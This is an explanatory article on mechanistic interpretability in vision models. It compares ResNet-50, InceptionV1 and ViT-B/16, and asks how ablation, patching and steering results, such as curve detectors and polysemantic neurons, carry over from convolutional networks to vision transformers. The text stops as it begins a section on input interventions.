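# Do intervention findings from convolutional networks hold in vision transformers?

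## What are the two kinds of network, and what is an intervention?

Image networks turn pixels into a usable output, such as a score for each of a thousand categories. A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small filters at every position of the image. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and lets the patches exchange information. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a network computes, began in vision with CNNs, especially the classifier InceptionV1. Much of the evidence came from interventions, in which researchers deleted or altered part of a network and measured the effect on its output. Most large image encoders are now ViTs, which raises the question of which interpretability techniques still work on them. A technique might also work on ViTs without giving the results it gave on CNNs.

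### One image through ResNet-50

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet family of networks. The 50-layer version became a standard subject for interpretability work. Its input is a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, with three numbers per pixel.

The first layer holds 64 filters. Each filter is a 7 by 7 grid of weights for each of the three colours, 147 weights in all. The network lays the filter over one small region of the image, multiplies every pixel value by the weight that sits on it and adds up the products. Then it moves the filter two pixels along and does the same again. This operation is convolution. Leaving out a normalisation step, the value of filter $c$ at position $(i,j)$ is

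$$a_c(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{u,v,k} w_c(u,v,k)\; x_k(2i+u,\,2j+v)\Big),$$

where $x_k$ is the image in colour $k$ and the ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The weights $w_c$ do not depend on the position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge in one corner responds to the same edge in the opposite corner. One filter thus produces one map of 112 by 112 numbers, and such a map is a channel.

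A pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, shrinks the maps to 56 by 56. Sixteen blocks of three convolutions follow. They shrink the grid from 56 positions on a side to 28, 14 and finally 7, while the number of channels grows from 256 to 512, 1,024 and 2,048. The network then averages each channel over its 49 positions, and one last layer converts the 2,048 averages into scores for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

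Each block also has a shortcut, which adds the block's input $x$ to the convolutions' output $F(x)$. The block then applies a ReLU to the sum, $y = F(x) + x$. Kaiming He and colleagues added the shortcuts because very deep networks without them trained badly. The position of that ReLU matters a good deal for interpretability.

### The same image through ViT-B/16

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer. ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in total. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 pixel values, and a linear map turns them into a vector of 768 numbers, called the patch token. The network adds a learned position vector to each token to record where the patch came from. It also puts a class token at the front, which belongs to no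 patch and which a classifier later uses to label the image.

ViT-B/16 represents an image as 197 tokens, one for each of 196 patches plus a class token. Each token is a vector of 768 numbers. This shape stays the same through all twelve layers, so each patch still has a separate vector after the last one. In ResNet-50, deeper layers have fewer positions and more channels.

Every layer does two things. In the attention step, tokens exchange information through 12 attention heads. A head computes three short vectors from each token, a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all tokens, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and hands the token the weighted average of the values:

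$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\big(qk^{\top}/\sqrt{64}\big), \qquad \text{output} = A v.$$

An attention head in the first layer of a vision transformer can carry information directly from the top left patch to the bottom right one, whereas a 3 by 3 filter in ResNet-50 reaches only the adjacent positions on its grid.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) comes next and processes each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers into 3,072 hidden units, called MLP neurons, applies a smooth variant of the ReLU and compresses the result back to 768. In total, ViT-B/16 has 36,864 MLP neurons and 144 attention heads. Attention heads have no counterpart in ResNet-50. An MLP neuron is probably the closest ViT equivalent of a channel, since it uses the same weights at every token and so produces a 14 by 14 map of values, plus one value at the class token.

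Both steps add their output to what was there before. Dosovitskiy and colleagues write this layer by layer, and if one strings their equations together, the tokens after the last layer are

$$z_{12} = z_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12}\big(\mathrm{attention}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell\big).$$

This running sum is the residual stream. Each attention term is a sum over 12 heads, so a researcher can list what each head added directly to the final class token.

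The shortcuts of a ResNet look as if they should allow the same bookkeeping, and they do not. Suppose a channel holds the value 3, the next block adds −5, and the block after that adds 2. In a residual stream the result is 0, and each of the three terms keeps its share. In a ResNet the ReLU turns 3 − 5 into 0 before the next block acts, the result is 2, and it is no longer clear how much of it to credit to the original 3. (Even in the ViT the list covers direct contributions only. The −5 may exist because of the 3.)

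### CLIP, which comes in both kinds

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained a model, CLIP, on 400 million images with their accompanying texts. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each produces a vector. For a batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ mismatched ones, which number about a billion at the batch size of 32,768. The finished model can classify images without further training. A user encodes a caption such as "A photo of a dog" for every category and picks the caption whose vector is closest to the image's.

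Radford and colleagues trained eight versions of CLIP, five with ResNet image encoders and three with ViTs. All eight used the same data and training objective, which makes them useful for comparing architectures. If an ImageNet classifier with a ResNet were compared with a CLIP model with a ViT, any difference could come from the data, the objective or the architecture. The match within CLIP is still imperfect, because the models differ in size and the team tuned its starting settings on the ResNet-50 version.

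CLIP's ResNets are not purely convolutional, because Radford and colleagues replaced the final averaging step with attention pooling, a single attention layer. Bu and Gandelsman (2025) describe this layer in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*. It treats each position of the last convolutional map as a token, puts the average of these tokens in front as a class token, and adds position vectors. It then runs several attention heads in parallel and keeps only the output at the class token. All of a CLIP ResNet's attention heads are in this final layer, so we can learn little about convolution from a result about those heads.

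No ReLU follows the pooling layer, so the output can be written as a sum. Bu and Gandelsman divide it into neuron-head pairs. Each pair is the contribution of one last-layer channel, which they call a "neuron", through one attention head.

### Changing the inside of a network

An activation is the value that a component produces on a particular input. Looking at activations can show that a channel's values are high on photographs of dogs, but not whether the channel affects the dog score. An intervention tests this by overwriting the activation while the network runs and measuring the change in the output. For a classifier, the output is usually a category's score or the overall accuracy. For CLIP, it can be the similarity between the image and a caption.

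Ablation removes a component's contribution. For example, a researcher can set one of ResNet-50's 2,048 final channels to zero at all 49 positions and count how many dog photographs the network then gets wrong. Instead of zero, mean ablation uses the component's average over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its value on another input. The choice can change the result. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, since an activation of zero has no special meaning.

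For example, Bu and Gandelsman ranked all neuron-head pairs in one of the larger CLIP ResNets by the size of their contributions and replaced the bottom 80% with their averages over 1,000 ImageNet images. ImageNet accuracy fell by only about 5% from 70.7%. Contributions were much less concentrated in whole neurons. When the researchers kept just the top 10% of units, accuracy was nearly 38% higher with pairs than with neurons. So the number of parts this network seems to need depends heavily on what one counts as a part.

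Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. For example, a researcher might run the network on a photograph of a cat, save the output of one attention head, then run the network on a photograph of a dog with the saved output in place and see whether the cat score rises. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the advantage over ablation with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model's activations carry many facts, including that the sentence is in English and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a component does damage if the component matters for any of these facts. Patching from "The Louvre is in" isolates the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence isolates the language. Similarly, patching between photographs of a cat and a dog on the same lawn isolates the animal, while patching between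 two dog photographs that differ only in whether there is snow on the ground isolates the background.

The direction of the copy also matters. Denoising copies activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not, and tests whether they are enough to restore it. Noising copies in the opposite direction and tests whether the behaviour needs the activations that were replaced. Heimersheim and Nanda use toy circuits to show why the two results can differ. If an output needs both A and B, restoring only A does not restore the output, because B is still wrong, but corrupting only A breaks it. If either A or B is enough, restoring only A works, but corrupting only A has no effect.

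That makes a null result hard to interpret. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on teaching these techniques to non-experts, treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. That interpretation would be wrong about A in the case where both are needed.

The terms "ablation" and "patching" overlap. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, counts the various ablations as forms of activation patching, and resample ablation is patching in the noising direction. For most purposes, ablation can be treated as a test of what the network loses without a component, and patching as a test of which difference between two inputs the component carries.

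Steering relies on features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) identifies features with directions in a layer's activation space. A direction can be a single unit or a weighted mix of many. Single units are convenient but often polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things; one unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations, $a \to a + \alpha d$, to test whether the output changes as the feature's label predicts. For example, one can add a "snow" direction to the patch tokens of a ViT and see whether the score for "sled" goes up. The same operation can control an image generator, and *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a software toolkit for interventions on vision transformers, includes an image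 encoder and a ready-made dictionary of features for this purpose.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour, though the two literatures use the word somewhat differently. For Olah and colleagues, a circuit consists of features and the weights that connect them, and researchers understand it by reading the weights. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a looser usage, common in work on transformers, in which a circuit is the collection of components responsible for a behaviour, and researchers test for it by patching. Researchers can find a circuit in this looser sense without knowing what algorithm it implements.

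### What it means for a finding to transfer

The weakest claim is that the method still runs. This is nearly trivial for ablation, since every network has activations and software can overwrite any of them. The Prisma toolkit does so for more than 75 image and video transformers. But methods with stronger requirements can fail, and the clearest failure involves moving a method from transformers to convolutional networks. Researchers had explained CLIP's ViTs by splitting the output into a sum of contributions from each layer. Bu and Gandelsman could not do this for CLIP's ResNets because those networks apply a ReLU after every addition, so they analyzed only the last convolutional block and the pooling layer.

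A stronger claim is that the same experiment gives the same pattern in both families, for example that a small share of the components accounts for most of the output. To test this, one must decide which part of a ViT to compare with a channel. The gap between neurons and neuron-head pairs within a single ResNet suggests that this choice could easily determine the result.

The strongest claim is that both networks contain the same mechanism, meaning that corresponding parts carry out the same steps. Similar behaviour is poor evidence for this. Olah and colleagues give the example of a detector for fur texture and a detector for whole dog bodies, which would be active on mostly the same photographs although they are different features. They argue that establishing a shared circuit requires finding matching features across several layers of several models and then showing that the same pattern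 of weights connects them. That standard would have to change for a comparison between a CNN and a ViT. InceptionV1 assembles its curve detectors through 5 by 5 grids of weights, and a ViT has no such grids between its layers, so any match would have to be at a more abstract level than the weights. As far as anyone has shown, how abstract a match can get before it stops being the same mechanism is a matter of judgement. Research on language models has met a similar difficulty. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) describes generalizability as a major gap in the field and proposes "axes of correspondence" along which researchers could compare the mechanisms of two models.

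Olah and colleagues conjectured that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, which they called universality. They also allowed that only some lessons might carry over between models, while researchers would have to learn others from scratch. Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was that a couple of simple features, including curve detectors, recurred in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, all of which are convolutional.

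## What did interventions on convolutional networks find?

### Removing single units

The simplest intervention removes one unit and counts the new mistakes. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) used it to check an assumption behind much interpretability research, that the units worth studying are the ones that respond clearly more to one class of image than to others. They tested a small network without convolutions that classifies handwritten digits, an 11-layer CNN for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. In the two CNNs, they treated each channel as a unit and set it to zero at every position.

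They measured preference with a selectivity index,

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class it responds to most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all other classes. A channel that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A channel that is active for only one class scores 1, and a channel with no preference scores 0.

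If a network relied mainly on its selective units, removing them should do the most damage. Morcos and colleagues found almost no such tendency. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, where 1 would mean that the two orderings agree perfectly. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. In ResNet-50, removing highly selective channels did no more harm than removing unselective ones. The researchers suggested that selectivity might even hurt a network, and that methods which study a unit through the images that activate it most may mislead. They measured selectivity only for classes, and warned that units selective for a feature, such as a texture, might behave differently.

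Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment and measured accuracy for each class separately. They used ResNet-18 and AlexNet, an early CNN with five convolutional layers, and trained both on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responds to beds. When the researchers removed it, overall accuracy on Places fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. Overall accuracy is the average over 365 classes, so a 23-point loss in one class lowers it by only 0.06 of a point.

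Many other units in the bed unit's layer also mattered to particular classes. For more than half of the units, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest loss was 50 points, while overall accuracy never fell by as much as one point. These maxima slightly overstate how specialised the units are. Any change to a network alters how it classifies some borderline images in every class, so the worst of 365 classes will look bad even if the unit has no speciality. But the classes that lost accuracy matched the images that activated the unit. For example, removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs. Each removal also slightly raised accuracy on a few classes, which had no visible connection to the unit.

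This also explains the result on selectivity. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing more selective units reduces overall accuracy less, but found that it does more damage to the worst-hit class. Removing a unit that works for only a few classes can hardly change an average over hundreds. The total size of a unit's weights, a much cruder measure, was the better predictor overall because it predicted both kinds of damage.

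Recognizing a class also depends on more than one unit. Zhou and colleagues removed units from the same AlexNet layer one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. On average, removing the first five lowered that accuracy by about 28 points and removing the first ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference. Bau and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, also removed the units most important to a class as a group. Group removal can reveal units that substitute for one another, which single-unit tests miss.

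CNNs do seem to have such spare capacity. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes and colleagues (2019) found that some units mattered for most classes, some for a few and some for none. They also found the same features in several units. Even after they removed about 80% of the filters in the most important layers, the network could recover to within 4 percentage points of its original performance.

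These ablations cannot show whether a network needs selective units, because they all start from a network that already has them. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) added a penalty on class selectivity to the training objective in *Selectivity considered harmful*. Their later review, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), reports that networks do not need to learn class selectivity, that learning it sometimes impairs them, and that reducing it made them more robust to realistic corruptions of the input. It suggests that class selectivity in single neurons may be a red herring.

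A network can recognise bedrooms with or without a bed unit. This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that their AlexNet had a bed unit and relied on it. If a ViT had no bed neuron, that would show that it stores the information differently, but would reveal little about how well it recognises beds.

### What else changes the damage

Morcos and colleagues also removed units cumulatively, in random order, and recorded how quickly accuracy fell. They compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising individual images. Memorising takes up more of the network's capacity, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to matter for accuracy. As expected, the memorising networks lost accuracy after fewer removals.

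The same pattern appeared among networks trained on correct labels. Across 192 CIFAR-10 networks with different training settings, robustness to unit removal had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images. So if a ViT loses less accuracy than a ResNet when a tenth of its units are removed, the reason could be attention or that this particular ViT generalises better.

Training methods also affect how well networks tolerate the removal of units. Dropout, which switches off a random fraction of units during training, made networks robust to removing up to that fraction, but memorising networks still failed quickly beyond it. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's activations using statistics from a batch of images, made CNNs more robust to removal and their channels less selective. ViTs normally use a different kind of normalisation, which is another difference between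 the two families unrelated to convolution or attention.

The damage also depends on what replaces the unit. In the CIFAR-10 networks, replacing channels with their average activation did significantly more harm than setting them to zero. This is a little surprising, since Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the mean. A likely reason is that the ReLU leaves many channels at zero in most places, so zero is an ordinary value for them. Using the average puts a weak signal everywhere, including places where the channel would have been zero. A ViT's residual stream has no ReLU, so zero may not be an ordinary value there.

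### Removing whole blocks

Veit and colleagues (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted blocks of trained ResNets one at a time, leaving only the shortcut in place. The networks lost little performance, even though each block contains hundreds of channels.

Their explanation starts from the shortcuts. Ignoring the final ReLU of each block, two blocks in a row compute

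$$y_2 = x + F_1(x) + F_2\big(x + F_1(x)\big).$$

Information from $x$ can reach the output through both blocks, only the first, only the second, or neither, which makes four paths. Each additional block doubles the number. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) adopts this explanation and states that $n$ blocks make $2^n$ paths and that deleting one block leaves $2^{n-1}$. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks and therefore 65,536 paths, of which 32,768 remain after one block is deleted. A network without shortcuts has a single path, so deleting any layer breaks it.

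Most of the paths are fairly short. In a network with $n$ blocks, $\binom{n}{k}$ paths pass through exactly $k$ of them, so ResNet-50 has 12,870 paths through exactly eight blocks and only one through all sixteen. Most of the learning also seems to happen in the short paths. In a 110-layer ResNet, most of the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights in training, came from paths of 10 to 34 layers. Trained ResNets also tolerate some reordering of their blocks, which suggests that a block can work without receiving exactly the output of the one before it.

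The path count explains why the network does not collapse, but it cannot predict how much accuracy drops after a deletion, because losing half of the paths does not mean losing half of the accuracy. $F_2$ also processes the sum of $x$ and $F_1(x)$, so the paths are not independent networks. "Ensemble" is therefore a helpful description but not a literal one.

If the picture is roughly right, though, a ViT should also tolerate the loss of a step. ViT-B/16 has a shortcut around each of its 12 attention steps and each of its 12 MLPs, which makes $2^{24}$, or nearly 17 million, paths. If it does tolerate losing a step, the tolerance comes from the shortcuts and has little to do with convolution.

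### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Ablation can show that a unit matters for bedrooms without showing what the unit computes or how. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied the computation itself in InceptionV1, and their most detailed case is a family of ten channels in layer 3b. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues argued that these channels, which they call neurons, detect curves. Each responds most to curves of one orientation and gradually less as the curve turns away from it. Together the ten cover roughly the full range of orientations.

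The network needs several layers to get there:

1. The first convolutional layer has filters for edges, i.e. for a boundary between light and dark at a particular angle.
2. The second layer has better edge detectors. Lines at right angles to the preferred edge inhibit them.
3. The third layer has detectors for small sets of nested curves, and others for an edge with short lines sticking out of it. They also respond weakly to a curve facing the opposite way, a flaw that the researchers call an echo.
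4. Layer 3a has proper curve detectors, still with echoes.
5. Layer 3b combines these into clean detectors without echoes.

The last step is an ordinary convolution over the 3a channels. A detector for a rainbow-shaped arch needs positive weights for a rising stroke on the left, a level stroke at the top and a falling stroke on the right, and negative weights for strokes that curve the other way. The ReLU then sets any negative total to zero. A detector for a different orientation can use much the same pattern of weights, rotated.

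Cammarata and colleagues tested this account mostly on one neuron, 3b:379 (neuron 379 of layer 3b). It is active in only 11% of cases, and very weakly in most of those. When they optimised an image from scratch to activate the neuron as strongly as possible, they got curves every time, even when they rewarded variety. They also drew artificial curves of varying radius and angle, and the best of these raised activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average. Colour and brightness made little difference.

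Angles were a good control because they have two straight sides and no arc. The neuron responded when one side lined up with the tangent of its preferred curve, and responded most when both sides nearly did. The response grew as the researchers rounded off the corner. A detector that adds up short strokes along an arc should behave this way.

The evidence from photographs is weaker. Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. Nearly all the images that strongly activated the neuron showed curves. But strong activations are so rare that most photographs containing a curve activated it weakly or not at all. The researchers therefore weighted each activation level by how often it occurs, $x \cdot p(x)$, as a rough measure of its contribution to the neuron's total output. By that measure, curves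 and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total.

The researchers attributed much of the other 45% to labelling errors. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata had begun to see after-images and could no longer trust his judgement of faint ones. When the team displayed which 3a channels had driven the neuron, many of the supposedly unrelated images turned out to contain subtle curves. This explanation is plausible, but the team overruled labels that did not fit, using tools built on its own account of the network. The artificial curves are better evidence, since nobody has to judge whether they are curves. However, tiny changes in their angle or curvature sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations, so the neuron is less reliable than the phrase "curve detector" implies.

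The most demanding test was to rebuild the curve-detecting circuit by hand. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues worked out the algorithm from InceptionV1's weights, then used its core ideas to set the weights of a small network without any training. The handmade neurons responded to artificial curves approximately as the originals did across a range of radii and orientations. This would probably have failed if their explanation had been only a plausible interpretation of suggestive images. The handmade neurons could still differ from the originals on photographs, which also contain texture, clutter and noise.

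There was also a hole in the family. When the researchers plotted the ten neurons' responses by angle, two large gaps appeared at the top of the circle and smaller ones at the bottom. Part of the reason is that InceptionV1 also has double curve detectors, neurons that respond to curves in two different orientations and help to fill the gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, went back to the same network with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE approximates a layer's activations $a$ as a sum of learned directions,

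$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, and its training pushes most of the strengths $f_i$ to zero for any given input. Since it has many more directions $d_i$ than the layer has neurons, it can find a feature that no single neuron represents. Gorton's SAEs found additional curve detectors that filled in earlier gaps, and they split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. So the family was more complete than it looked, but part of it was invisible to anyone who examined one neuron at a time. A search for curve neurons in a ViT could miss curve features in the same way.

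Curve detectors also illustrate the caveat about class selectivity. Neuron 3b:379 responds strongly to clocks and would also respond to wheels and cups, so its class selectivity should be low, yet it is highly selective for a shape. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 experiment by Ukita in which removing units with strong orientation preferences did more damage than removing units with weak ones. Still, most of the evidence in *Curve Detectors* concerns what activates the neurons, whereas ablation measures how much the network's final answer depends on them.

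### The cat-and-car neuron

Neuron 4e:55, deeper in InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues described it as polysemantic, and it became the standard example of why researchers cannot understand a network simply by interpreting one neuron at a time.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account from 2023, illustrates this with two neurons that store five concepts. Neuron A at 0.5 and neuron B at 0 means "dog", while A at 1 and B at 0.5 means "apple". When two concepts are present at once, their activations can add up to the pattern for a third. This is rarely a problem if the concepts seldom occur together, as with cats' faces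 and car bonnets. On this view, which concepts share a neuron is more or less accidental, and researchers have to disentangle them first, usually with an SAE.

On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, who co-wrote the original work and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew much of this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis. He argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He had looked at the images for 4e:55 hundreds of times before he asked what single thing they might have in common. It then seemed obvious to him that they shared a V shape.

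The new reading covers more than the two original examples. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push it in the other direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The dobermann's face is the most informative example, because a unit for animal faces should respond to one. Cammarata, in passages quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

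In his account, a neuron can acquire several meanings as it learns, through a process he calls recursive generalisation. His example comes from a language model, where a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He thinks these meanings share a neuron because one grew out of another, whereas under superposition they would share it only because they rarely occur together.

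Cammarata's other main result concerns InceptionV1's last layer, where the original researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons. He attributes this to the architecture and says that with ordinary later improvements to it, and no change in model size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer become easily interpretable. For the comparison with ViTs, this may matter more than the cat-and-car neuron. If modest architectural changes can make nearly all the neurons in a CNN's last layer interpretable, then CNNs in general have no fixed amount of polysemanticity. A researcher who finds more interpretable neurons in a ViT than in the original InceptionV1 may only be seeing the difference between a 2014 architecture and a newer one.

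Much of the dispute is about what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The network has not changed, so the increase must come from better tools, a looser criterion, or both. Mowshowitz also warns against comparing the 1.7% with the roughly 90% that Cammarata reports for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, as if both had been measured in the same way.

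Nanda has a second objection, which would apply even if the labels were right. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that researchers can understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron for pointed objects could play a quite different role in combination with others. Other critics are harsher. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

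The V-shape reading of 4e:55 seems better than the old one, but it has not yet been tested the way 3b:379 was. Someone could draw V shapes at many angles and widths, measure the neuron's response, and check whether the same rule predicts its response to cat legs, which were also on the original list. It would also help to know how later layers use the neuron. If a car detector uses it as evidence of a V-shaped front, then the network represents the shape. But if the detector needs other neurons to cancel out a "cat" signal first, superposition is still a fair description, whatever the pictures have in common.

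### The claims to test on transformers

1. Removing one unit hardly changes overall accuracy, but it can cost a particular class ten points or more.
2. A unit's class selectivity predicts the damage to its worst-hit class. It does not predict a large loss of overall accuracy.
3. A class relies heavily on a small group of units, so that removing ten of them can cost it over 40 points.
4. Removing units in early layers does more damage than removing them in late layers, as Morcos and colleagues found in all three of their networks.
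5. Setting a unit to zero does less damage than replacing it with its average.
6. The network survives the deletion of a whole block with little loss.
7. Simple features such as curves form families that cover all orientations, and researchers can work out from the weights how the network computes them.
8. Some units respond to several unrelated things, and an SAE can separate these into simpler features. Cammarata disputes the word "unrelated".

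## Does the same intervention mean the same thing in both?

A researcher could repeat the experiment behind each of these claims on a ViT with a few lines of code, but it may not be the same experiment. Setting a unit to zero is the same operation in any network, but its effect depends on what values the unit normally takes and where its output goes next. Both differ between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16.

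### How much one deletion removes

In ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, each of the 2,048 channels has 49 positions, and the classifier uses only their average. Deleting a channel at all 49 positions therefore sets one of the classifier's 2,048 inputs to zero. Deleting it at one position can have the same effect or almost none, depending on how the activation is distributed. If the channel is 4.9 at one position and zero elsewhere, deleting that position reduces the average from 0.1 to zero. If the channel is 0.1 everywhere, deleting one position removes only 1/49 of the same average.

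An MLP neuron in ViT-B/16 has 197 values, one for the class token and one for each of the 196 patch tokens. At each token, the network multiplies the neuron's value by a fixed vector of 768 output weights and adds the result to that token. After the last layer, the classifier uses only the class token, so deleting a last-layer neuron at all 197 tokens has the same effect as deleting it at the class token alone. In earlier layers, deleting a neuron at the patch tokens also matters, because later attention heads can carry its contribution from there to the class token. A change at one token can reach every other token at the next attention step, while a change at one position in the middle of ResNet-50 affects only nearby positions for several layers.

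The comparison also depends on which ResNet channels are matched with ViT neurons. ResNet-50's 2,048 final channels are the outputs of a block, after the shortcut is added. Each holds a running total, so setting it to zero deletes what several blocks contributed. Its ViT counterpart is one of the 768 coordinates of the residual stream. An MLP neuron is more like a channel inside a ResNet block, whose value passes through one more set of weights before it is added to the total. Someone who deletes final channels in a ResNet and MLP neurons in a ViT is removing totals from the first and single contributions from the second, and should expect the ViT to look more robust for that reason alone.

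### What to put in the unit's place

Let $a(x)$ be a unit's activation on image $x$. The three common ablations replace it as follows:

$$\text{zero: } a(x) \to 0, \qquad \text{mean: } a(x) \to \bar a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} a(x_n), \qquad \text{resample: } a(x) \to a(x'),$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are reference images and $x'$ is another image, usually a random one. Suppose the network multiplies the unit's activation by a weight $w$ and adds it to a category's score, and nothing else changes. The score then changes by

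$$-w\,a(x), \qquad w\,(\bar a - a(x)), \qquad w\,(a(x') - a(x)).$$

Suppose a unit has an average of 2.0, a value of 2.1 on the current image and an output weight of 3. Zero ablation lowers the score by 3 × 2.1 = 6.3, while mean ablation lowers it by 3 × (2.1 − 2.0) = 0.3. Resample ablation lowers it by 0.9 if the unit's value on the replacement image is 1.8, and raises it by 0.9 if that value is 2.4.

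The first two results differ by a factor of 21 because they measure different things. Nearly all of the 6.3 is a constant that the unit adds on every image, which a fixed bias could add instead. The 0.3 is what the unit contributes because of this particular image. If the aim is to find units that carry information about dogs, zero ablation would greatly overstate this unit's importance.

Zero ablation and mean ablation have nearly the same effect on a unit that is usually off. If the value is still 2.1 and the weight 3, but the average is 0.1 because a ReLU holds the unit at zero on most images, zero ablation lowers the score by 6.3 and mean ablation by 6.0. On an image where the unit is off, zero ablation changes nothing, while mean ablation adds 0.3 to the score. Weak signals of this kind probably caused the damage in Morcos and colleagues' CNNs.

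The MLPs in ViT-B/16 use a GELU instead of a ReLU. A GELU multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than that input. An input of −3 gives about −0.004, but an input of −1 gives −0.16, so a GELU neuron that is "off" often has a slightly negative value, which zero still approximates fairly well.

Zero does not mean "off" in the residual stream or in the output of an attention head, which is a weighted average of value vectors. The coordinates can be positive or negative, and one that stays between 1.9 and 2.1 on every photograph is never near zero. A ViT also normalises each token before every attention step and every MLP, rescaling its 768 numbers to a standard spread. Deleting a large component of the token therefore enlarges the remaining components that the next step receives.

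The alternatives to zero also have problems. Replacing a unit's value with its average can give a value that no image produces, such as 2 for a unit that is always either 0 or 4. Resampling gives a realistic value, but from the wrong image, and the result depends on which image it was. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, a study of a language model, found large differences between individual replacements and averaged over 15 of them.

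So the fifth claim, that zero ablation does less damage than mean ablation, depends partly on ReLUs. It would probably weaken for MLP neurons in a ViT, and it may reverse for attention heads and the residual stream, where the constant part can be large.

### Removing part of the image

Researchers also intervene on the input. For example, they remove a dog's snout from an image and run the network again to test whether it recognises the dog by its snout. Convolutional networks and vision transformers differ in which input interventions are possible.

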